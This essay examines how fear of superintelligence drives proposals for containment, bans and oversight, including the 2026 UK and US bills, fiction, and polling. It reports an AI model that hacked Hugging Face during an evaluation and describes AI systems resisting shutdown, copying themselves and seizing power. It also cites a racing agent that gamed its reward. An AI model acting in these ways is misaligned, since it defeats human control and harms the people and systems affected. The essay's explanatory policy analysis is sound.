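# How Fear of Superintelligence Shapes AI Policy: Containment, Bans and Oversight as Social Responses

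## What the countermeasures are and what it means to explain them socially

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers, including some who build today's most capable models, think such a system could escape human control and do irreversible harm. For decades, mostly philosophers, computer scientists and novelists worried about this, but since 2023 it has become a political issue. Campaigners have asked governments to confine dangerous systems, ban the building of superintelligence, or supervise the companies that might build it, and in September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to that effect. Some observers explain these demands by the machines themselves, while others look to the people making the demands and the stories, organisations and interests behind them.

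### Superintelligence and existential risk

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about it. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill. He and others fear that it poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under a regime that people can never remove.

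The argument that a superintelligence might escape control joins two ideas. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. The second idea, from Bostrom, is that a system will find almost any goal easier to reach if it stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gathers resources, so a very capable system would tend to do these things whatever its builders had asked of it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a superintelligent system has the single goal of making paper clips. It takes resources from every other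 activity, works out that people will try to stop it, and comes to treat them as a threat. The story requires only a badly specified goal and enough ability to win the conflict that follows, not malice or consciousness.

Critics dispute several of these steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless someone programs one in. The Brookings commentary also treats AI systems as tools that do nothing until people instruct them, but it adds that developers often give instructions that don't capture what they meant. One agent, trained to collect points in a racing game, went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Brookings accepted that the same kind of error in a superintelligent system would be extremely risky. It disagreed with the alarmed camp about timing, because in July 2025 it saw no evidence that AI agents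 were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That judgement has not held up well, but the argument about what would happen if such systems arrived does not depend on it.

Lawmakers have not adopted Bostrom's definition, and the differences are large enough to change what a law would forbid. Sanders and Casar's summary of their US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This includes machines that only match people, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence, a stage short of superintelligence. A separate test covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. In the press, Cappelletti (2026), in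 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the first test too narrowly, as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability.

ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the British draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not measure intelligence, so it would exclude a program that outdid every living mathematician but could do nothing against the state. It might include a system with a much narrower range of talents, all useful for attacking computer networks.

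The term is also used as a label for AI of any ability. At the end of September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that rebranded AI across US federal agencies as "Super Intelligence", as The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported. Since then, the phrase can refer to an ordinary chatbot in American official language. Headlines and survey questions from late 2026 may use either meaning, so it helps to check which one applies before drawing conclusions from them.

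### Three families of countermeasure

A countermeasure here is any proposal meant to prevent harm from superintelligence. Most fall into one of three groups: containment, bans and moratoriums, and oversight.

Containment means keeping a dangerous system physically or digitally confined. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published by the Australian government in November 2026, is a modest example. It is for organisations that test what AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) can do in cyber security, sometimes with the model's built-in safeguards switched off. It recommends that testers work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its tools or network access, give it few permissions, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. They should not rely only on the model's own safeguards or on written instructions to it, because the barrier has to hold even if the model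 misbehaves. The guidance covers present-day agents in test environments, not those in everyday use. It is far from a plan for containing a superintelligence, though the same principle applies.

A ban forbids an activity permanently. A moratorium halts it until stated conditions are met. The British bill is a ban, and its drafters faced an awkward problem, which is how to outlaw the making of something that nobody has made. ControlAI's answer was to regulate what would come before it. The draft covers three sorts of precursor:

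- resources, above all compute, meaning the capacity of specialised chips to run AI workloads, whose larger suppliers would have to record who gets how much and for what purpose;
- skills, such as breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing weapons without meaningful human direction, which developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving;
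- "accelerants", chiefly the automation of AI research itself, which would be a crime to pursue.

Under the draft, a developer who set out to make a model materially better at one of the listed skills would commit an offence even if no superintelligence resulted, and good intentions would be no defence. Individuals could face life imprisonment. Companies could face fines of £18 million or a tenth of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would normally order the destruction of the forfeited models. Although the law has "superintelligence" in its title, in practice it would apply to research on much less capable systems. Its supporters would say this is intentional, since a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. To opponents, it looks like a ban on much ordinary AI development.

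Bans and moratoriums are easy to confuse because campaigners describe both as prohibitions. Signatories of the October 2025 open letter, reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, call for "a prohibition" on developing superintelligence, but this is a moratorium with demanding conditions, since it could end once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Sanders and Casar propose both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a moratorium on other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules.

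Oversight lets development continue under supervision. A licence requires a developer to get permission before acting. In an audit, an outside examiner checks whether a company meets a standard, while an inspection gives public officials access to check directly. The current American example is an audit arrangement among six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). In December 2026 they agreed to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month to monitor model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This is one of the lighter forms of oversight, because the accord is voluntary and the companies hire the auditors themselves. The Sanders and Casar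 bill is among the strictest. It would require developers of advanced systems to get federal approval before deployment, and a cabinet-level agency would monitor those systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command.

As that bill shows, one proposal can draw on more than one family, but the families rest on different assumptions about the danger. Containment assumes that people can confine a system cleverer than they are. Oversight assumes that examiners can recognise a dangerous system and will examine it in time. Many supporters of a ban doubt both assumptions and conclude that the only safe course is not to build superintelligence. But a ban needs a definition that courts can apply and a way to detect violations in every country with enough chips to build such a system, and opponents doubt that either is available.

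### A short chronology

- **July 2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, calls for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful models.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of prominent people sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a prohibition on superintelligence.
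- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported.
- **September 2026:** The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduces the British bill on the 8th, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil the American one on the 23rd.

### Why people demand a measure, and whether the danger warrants it

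Suppose a fire alarm rings in an office block and everyone on the third floor walks out. An observer might ask why they left. Perhaps they had a drill last week, a warden told them to go, or two senior people stood up and the rest followed. The observer might also ask whether the building is on fire. Details about drills and wardens won't settle that, so somebody has to look for smoke. But finding smoke wouldn't fully explain why people left, since those on the fourth floor may have heard the same bell and stayed at their desks.

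A social explanation accounts for why people hold a belief or back a policy by appealing to culture, interests or institutions, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. Saying that a senator supports a ban because voters are frightened, or because a well-run campaign supplied the text, is a social explanation. Evidence about whether a superintelligence would escape control has to come from the study of machines.

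The British bill shows how easily the argument for a measure gets mixed up with the social explanation of it. Sobel's case to Parliament was about the technology. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes Sobel's claim that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", and the warning that such a system could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The same article reports that ControlAI drew up the bill and is working with legislators in other countries on similar ones. Admirers will repeat Sobel's argument and critics will bring up ControlAI, and both will have their facts right, but the argument is about whether a ban is needed, while ControlAI's role helps explain how the bill came about.

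On one reading of events since 2023, the measures follow from the technology. Models became much more capable, some behaved in ways their makers had not intended, and people who understood this asked for protection in proportion to the danger. Supporters of this reading can cite Cappelletti's report that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking personally, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present path. Supporters can also cite an actual incident, the hacking of Hugging Face. If this reading is right, demands for control should grow as capabilities and incidents do, be strongest among those who know the systems best, and look much alike wherever the technology is the same.

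On the rival reading, the measures follow from culture, organisation and interest. People already knew stories about creations that turn on their makers, campaign groups had the money and skill to turn unease into draft laws, and some politicians and companies stood to gain from particular rules. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, predicted an intelligence explosion and wanted to hasten it, claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Sixty years later, campaigners treat much the same prediction as grounds for prohibition, so the prediction alone cannot have produced the policy. Governments facing the same technology have also chosen differently. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that ministers would not support it but were considering narrower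 measures against national security risks. If this reading is right, the demands should vary with who is organised, which older laws are available to copy, and who benefits.

None of this evidence is decisive. Good wrote before there was any such system to test, and a defender of the technological reading can fairly reply that opinion changed because the machines did. The employees' endorsements are also ambiguous, because we would expect them on either reading. The employees know the systems from the inside, but they also work in a small professional world with its own habits of thought.

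Both readings can be partly true, and they may apply to different parts of the story. Advances in AI might explain why alarm rose after 2023, while the work of organisers explains why it reached Parliament as a criminal ban and not as a licensing scheme. People can respond to a real danger with a badly designed remedy, and they can also adopt a sensible precaution for poor reasons.

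## Stories and religious patterns behind the fear

People told stories about creations that turn on their makers long before anyone could build one. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) the creature destroys its maker's family, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill almost everyone. If culture drives the demand for controls on AI, that demand may come partly from such stories. Novelists also imagined how people might respond, although critics usually mention the stories for their threats. By 1965 they had described a purge of machines, a set of built-in safety rules and a religious ban.

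### Remedies in fiction

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) takes place in a remote country whose people have destroyed most of their machinery. A professor there had argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals ever did and would eventually supplant humanity. The professor feared the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines were changing, not any machine that already existed. The Erewhonians were persuaded, so they scrapped everything invented in the previous 271 years and outlawed further improvements. They settled on 271 years after a long quarrel about whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, which they finally decided to include in the ban.

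Butler was writing satire, but the British bill also had to draw a line among ordinary machines, and any line would deprive somebody of a useful tool. Under the bill, as in Erewhon, the penalty is destruction.

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories around 1940, partly out of irritation with plots in which the robot attacks its maker. He called the fear behind those plots the "Frankenstein complex", and in his stories it is strong enough that governments ban robots from most uses on Earth. In response, the engineers build three laws into every robot. A robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Many of the stories are about how these laws go wrong. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), managers weaken the first law in a few robots so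 that they will stop interrupting work near radiation to rescue the staff, and one of them becomes dangerous. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that run the world economy extend their duty to protect people into a duty to protect humanity, and quietly make the important decisions themselves.

People who train a model to refuse harmful requests or accept a shutdown command share Asimov's idea that safety belongs inside the machine. The Australian guidance on test environments is closer to Asimov's doubts, because it advises testers not to rely on a model's own safeguards. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Čapek's robot. It treats Asimov's laws as duties of designers, producers and operators, on the grounds that the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

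In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), humanity fought a crusade against computers long ago. It is called the Butlerian Jihad, and many readers think the name alludes to *Erewhon*. The crusade's chief commandment survives in scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." People with special training do the calculating instead. According to one character, people had handed their thinking to machines, which let the machines' owners enslave them, so the crusade was partly a revolt against other people. Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to Herbert's ban. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, and it also uses the human mind as its standard, covering even systems that only match human performance.

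The 2017 resolution is documented evidence that fiction reached lawmakers. For the 2026 bills, the only evidence of influence is their resemblance to the stories. This evidence is weak, because a novelist and a legislator might independently think of destroying, restraining or forbidding an artefact that people fear.

### The apocalyptic pattern

Some scholars trace the fear to religious ideas much older than the novel. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, named this reading "apocalyptic AI" in 2008. He found that popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil repeat the promises of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world ends and people enter a perfect new one in better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil were enthusiasts, so Geraci's account was at first mostly about hope.

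*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies the same idea to people who expect disaster. It describes a six-stage sequence that recurs in most stories about a catastrophe followed by a new age, and compares that sequence with AI doom in general. The comparison is easier to judge against a single text, so the table sets the sequence beside the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023.

| Stage | What the letter contains |
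|---|---|
| Discontent with the present | Laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody understands |
| Prophecy | Nonhuman minds might eventually outnumber and outsmart people |
| Tribulation | Machines spread propaganda and take over jobs, including fulfilling ones |
| Threat to survival | Humanity loses control of its civilisation |
| Deliverance | Developers pause for at least six months and agree safety rules that outside experts audit |
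| Utopia | Everyone enjoys a "long AI summer" |

The letter fits the pattern well, but so do many ordinary warnings. A health officer who warns a town about its water also describes a bad situation, predicts harm and offers a way out. An important difference is that in the religious versions the tribulation has to happen, because it separates the worthy from the rest and clears the way for paradise. The letter's signatories thought people could avoid the harm with the help of auditors and regulators.

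The similarities don't justify Thelot's conclusion that policymakers need not pay the warnings much attention, and that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears they bring to the surface. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard had read before he worked out, in 1933, how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy on a large scale. Szilard later said he kept the patent secret because of Wells. His fear came partly from fiction, and it was correct. Thelot also points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The list is a fair reason to distrust the next person who names a date, but it could contain only failed predictions, because nobody would be left to compile it after a correct one.

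The anthropologist Beth Singler proposes an "anthropology of anxiety", a method that does not depend on whether the fear is justified. It involves recording incidents of fear, describing their forms and looking for the cultural influences on them. When the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in October 2018 of a humanoid robot leaping over obstacles, for example, Singler collected the reactions on Twitter. Many were jokes, and several referred to Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Singler adapts an older anthropological account of taboo as "matter out of place" to argue that people grow anxious when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one.

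Singler also studied LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking, where a member argued in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned the topic, saying the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Other members saw a resemblance to the God they had learned about in Sunday school. Singler argues that apocalyptic talk is a call to action as well as a story. In this case, a reader who believed the argument would have had a reason to build the feared machine as fast as possible. Apocalyptic fear of AI therefore does not by itself lead to a ban, and an account of the policies has to explain why people chose bans over other responses.

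### Superintelligence as a charismatic threat

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) makes a bolder claim, that the stories make people worry too much. The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the quality that sets a person apart and leads others to treat that person as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Agar and Vilaça extend the term to threats, much as conservationists already apply it to species. The public cares a good deal about the Siberian tiger, a charismatic species, and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet to the tiger and climate change, a less charismatic threat, to the mole-rat.

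Frightened people can still compare one danger with another. Charisma is meant to explain why some threats seem too extraordinary for such comparison. Superintelligence seems more extraordinary than most because its thinking is by definition beyond ours. A chess novice can hope to understand a grandmaster's moves through study, but people cannot hope to catch up with a superintelligence that way. Agar and Vilaça add the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If fear of an AI like Skynet takes up too much of it, less remains for climate change, pandemics or the workers whom present-day AI displaces.

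To tell justified worry from unjustified worry, they separate two causes of change. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a paper showing that a dangerous fungus had begun to infect mammals. An extrinsic cause, such as a television drama about the same fungus, changes how much people worry without adding evidence. They accept that superintelligence is possible and that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry a little more, but they attribute part of the increase in worry to films.

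Their remedy is "imagination insurance", in which people list as many possible causes of extinction as they can before deciding how much to worry about each. The list should draw on places whose stories Hollywood has not told. One of the two had watched people in Tonga discuss their future in ways unfamiliar to a Western-trained academic. This advice concerns which threats people consider, and it would neither support nor rule out a ban.

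The claim that people worry too much about superintelligence is the weak point, because it requires some idea of how much worry is right, and Agar and Vilaça say plainly that they offer no such analysis. They also concede that a film can move worry in the right direction. They think *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) may have brought concern about the climate closer to a sensible level, even though climate scientists do not take its abrupt ice age seriously. *The Terminator* could have done the same for AI. On their own test, OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face is an intrinsic cause of worry, since it is evidence about what AI systems do.

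The borrowing from Weber also leaves out obedience. In Weber's sociology, charisma is a form of authority in which followers obey a prophet or a war leader because they recognise exceptional gifts, but nobody obeys a fictional AI like Skynet. If charisma in Weber's sense influences AI policy, it probably belongs to the people who give the warnings.

### Fiction in the news and in people's minds

All of this assumes that the stories reach people and change what they think. News coverage of AI did become more alarming after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 articles about AI from popular English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, featured experts and political leaders more, and associated AI more closely with dangers and risks. In *‘What they’re not telling you about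 ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. "Impending danger" was the most common theme, at 37 per cent.

However, headlines about the dangers of AI do not always refer to extinction. For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) searched British newspapers for articles on AI as an existential risk from the six months after the launch. Of 423 results, 196 were relevant, and most of those mentioned the risk only in passing. Horváthová then read five closely. Typically the journalist quoted a famous person on the end of humanity, said little about how it would happen, and moved on to jobs, disinformation or the Scottish economy. Some articles borrowed openly from fiction. One in the *Daily Mail* described killer robots as a "battlefield reality" and no longer a "sci-fi dystopia",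 while a critical piece in *The Guardian* used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* as good and bad models for thinking about AI. Five articles are a small basis for conclusions about the British press, and Horváthová's declared opposition to talk of distant AI catastrophe may have affected the selection and interpretation of them.

Journalists also compare AI to real dangers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which comparisons with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change were common. Campaigners have not always welcomed the association with Hollywood films. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

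The best evidence on how readers use such references comes from Budapest. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students from non-technical subjects, half of them interviewed in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, and asked separately what they expected to happen. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. The students imagined bad futures easily, often naming a film instead of giving a description ("Like the Matrix!"), but their good futures were vague or amounted to better household gadgets. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

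Yet most of the students thought the films contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes a century or two away. Many of those interviewed later had used ChatGPT or similar tools and relied less on films. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that, contrary to the usual complaint about Hollywood, people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. The sample was small, young and educated, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The interviews still show that people can take most of their images of AI from stories but far fewer of their beliefs about it.

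Interviews cannot show whether a film changed anyone's opinion, and few researchers have tested this experimentally. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Participants read a hopeful sentence about AI, a frightening one, both or neither. Some also saw one of three sets of pictures: household assistants, friendly robots, or film villains (Skynet, a Terminator and Marvel's Ultron). The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it. The pictures alone made no significant difference, but they had a small effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw the household assistants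 with the hopeful one.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young report a similar finding for autonomous weapons in Good Authority. They surveyed 1,000 Americans and asked half of them about science fiction films before asking about the weapons. Neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" changed opinion overall, but people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder. In the survey that Bingaman and colleagues used, however, frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of AI in general. According to a University of Delaware summary, 67 per cent of them wanted more AI development, against 55 per cent of people who never watched any science fiction. Neither correlation shows whether the films changed people's opinions, because people choose what they watch.

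The causal evidence is therefore thin. The experiments tested the effect of a few words, a picture or a reminder, but a lifetime of films may have a larger effect. They also measured attitudes to AI or to weapons, but someone could be wary of both without wanting Parliament to outlaw superintelligence.

### Whether the fear is Western

If inherited stories produce the fear, it should differ between cultures with different stories. A popular version of this idea holds that fear of robots is Western because Europeans and Americans grew up with Frankenstein's monster, while the Japanese grew up with Astro Boy, a robot hero who protects people. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, seems at first to support this. People in Europe and North America were on average more likely to feel nervous about AI, and people in Asia were more likely to be excited about products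 that use it.

But Latin America was on the excited side too. Most Latin Americans come from Christian cultures that share the Book of Revelation with Texas and Poland, and they know Hollywood films as well as Europeans do. Neither the religious pattern nor the films can explain why they are keener on AI than Europeans. Ipsos suggests that older attitudes to economic, social and geopolitical questions are driving attitudes to AI. That explanation seems more promising, though the regional averages cannot confirm it.

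People outside the West worry about AI too. Pew Research Center's 2025 analysis *How People Around the World View AI* covered 25 countries on six continents and found more people concerned than excited about the use of AI. In 2026, Ipsos found the two feelings almost equally common, often in the same person. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that a machine becomes eerie when it looks almost human, an idea now known as the uncanny valley.

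Both surveys asked about AI in general, and some of the Ipsos questions were about everyday products and services. A person in Jakarta may be excited about a translation app and still fear a machine that could overpower the state, and a nervous Belgian may be thinking only about their job. A proper test of the claim would ask people in many countries about superintelligence itself.

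## What surveys and experiments show about public fear

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026, and a few asked directly whether it might end humanity. Most Americans said that AI was developing too fast, that they were at least somewhat worried about human survival, and that they wanted safety rules. But very few named AI among the issues that mattered most to them, and more people feared what others would do with AI than feared AI acting on its own.

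News stories often don't distinguish between dislike of AI, fear of extinction and support for regulation. Someone may dislike AI because of chatbots in their child's school, think extinction is possible without worrying much about it, and support safety tests for the same reason they support restaurant inspections. A politician who hears only that the public is afraid of AI can't tell whether voters want superintelligence banned. To find out, the politician needs separate figures for how many people dislike AI, how many fear extinction, how important they consider the subject and which measures they support.

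### General dislike and the middle answer

The evidence that Americans dislike AI is solid. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys from that year, by Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Two of the surveys show that the size of the gap depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer.

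| | Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,488 adults | 1,397 adults |
| Subject of the question | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives |
| Negative | 52% more concerned than excited | 55% more harm than good |
| Middle | 37% | Not offered |
| Positive | 9% more excited than concerned | 34% more good than harm |
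| Negative answers for each positive one | 5.8 | 1.6 |

Critics of AI outnumber enthusiasts almost six to one in the Pew survey, but less than two to one in the Quinnipiac survey. The negative share is nearly the same in both, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's, which offered no middle answer. Many people who say AI will do more good than harm probably have mixed feelings about it, and say so when they can. The two surveys are only roughly comparable, because feeling excited about something differs from expecting it to do good. But a Gallup survey of 3,270 adults in May also offered a middle answer, and it too found only 9 per cent positive.

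Leaving out an answer option can also change a poll's political conclusion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September. On AI, 23 per cent trusted the Democratic Party more, 21 per cent trusted the Republican Party more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a survey of registered voters, came out the next day and showed the Democrats leading on AI by 42 per cent to 29. It did not offer "no difference between the parties" as an answer, but 13 per cent volunteered it. The two polls sampled different groups, but the missing option may well explain much of the Democrats' lead.

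Roser included only surveys that choose people at random. Many other polls, including YouGov's, use opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a caution, Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent agreed. Figures for young adults from opt-in panels therefore need particular care.

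Much of the dislike of AI is mild. In a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April, 1,099 adult citizens could choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI; 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". In October, Ipsos offered 2,545 adults stronger language, and 17 per cent rated AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2 per cent rated it "extremely good".

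### Fear of extinction

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac combined the first two groups and reported that 73 per cent were concerned. International Business Times described this concern as fear in its headline, *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

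The wording makes it easy to agree, because people can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen without believing that it will. The political magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a more demanding question between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 per cent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a third poll, reported in mid-September in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

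These results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty doesn't think it likely but still has good reason to be very concerned. But a campaigner can choose which result to cite, and "three-quarters of Americans are concerned" would make a very different headline from "a quarter of American voters think it likely".

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, autonomous AI agents harming humanity or people using AI to harm humanity. People using AI, the more familiar danger, came first by 52 per cent to 33. This is some evidence against explaining public concern mainly by films such as *The Terminator*. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that, when asked only about AI models harming people on their own initiative, most Americans do worry about it.

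### How much the issue matters to voters

The Argument also asked voters for their two top issues, and 6 per cent named AI. According to Jain, a quarter of all voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but did not name it. Since 27 per cent in total thought extinction likely, only about 2 per cent of voters both expected it and named AI. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expect extinction, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but about nine in ten people who expect extinction care more about at least two other issues. Expecting extinction seems to make little difference to whether a voter treats AI as important.

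One explanation, from Jain and a colleague, is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect in their own lives. They thought a crisis could change this quickly, and compared it with abortion, where polls did not reveal how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Fatalism may be another explanation, since people who feel they can't control AI have little reason to base their vote on it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) quote Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* and then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

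The Argument's poll came before the summer's events, so the 6 per cent may have grown. Many voters still seemed not to have connected AI with party politics by late September. Quinnipiac asked registered voters which party would do better on seven issues. On AI, 16 per cent offered no opinion, against 4 to 6 per cent on each of the others. In the same survey, 71 per cent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, but a voter can hold this preference and still choose a candidate based on the cost of living.

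### Support for rules, a pause or a ban

Public support for AI rules in general is overwhelming, even when pollsters mention a drawback. In Quinnipiac's September poll of adults, 86 per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed.

A poll's sponsor can matter, because it may choose the questions and decide which answers to publicise. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's collection of polls, includes one by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Even with that partner, Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, so sponsorship by safety campaigners alone does not explain the result.

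How pollsters describe the alternative still affects the answers. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of people in the 2025 Axios Harris poll preferred companies to develop AI slowly and get it right first time, while 23 per cent preferred them to go fast and make mistakes. Few people would choose an option that includes mistakes. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a question with a more appealing alternative. In August, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

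More people want AI development to slow down than to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, while 30 per cent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", which is a moratorium rather than a ban. CBS News had reported a fortnight earlier that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

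The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, reported a higher figure from its own survey. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers interviews with 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, shortly before the letter appeared. The institute announced that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or should wait until it was proved safe or controllable. That total combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a moratorium, so it doesn't show that most Americans want a ban. The sponsor's interest is a reason for caution, though the gap between 64 per cent and Quinnipiac's 30 may be due more to the questions. The institute's survey asked about superhuman AI, which nobody has yet been able to use, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful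 AI systems", which may suggest something closer to existing products.

None of these questions described the measures before legislators, such as the life sentences in the British bill or the new cabinet-level agency in Sanders and Casar's bill. Americans also do not support every proposed ban. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries other than software engineering and manufacturing.

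### Before and after July 2026

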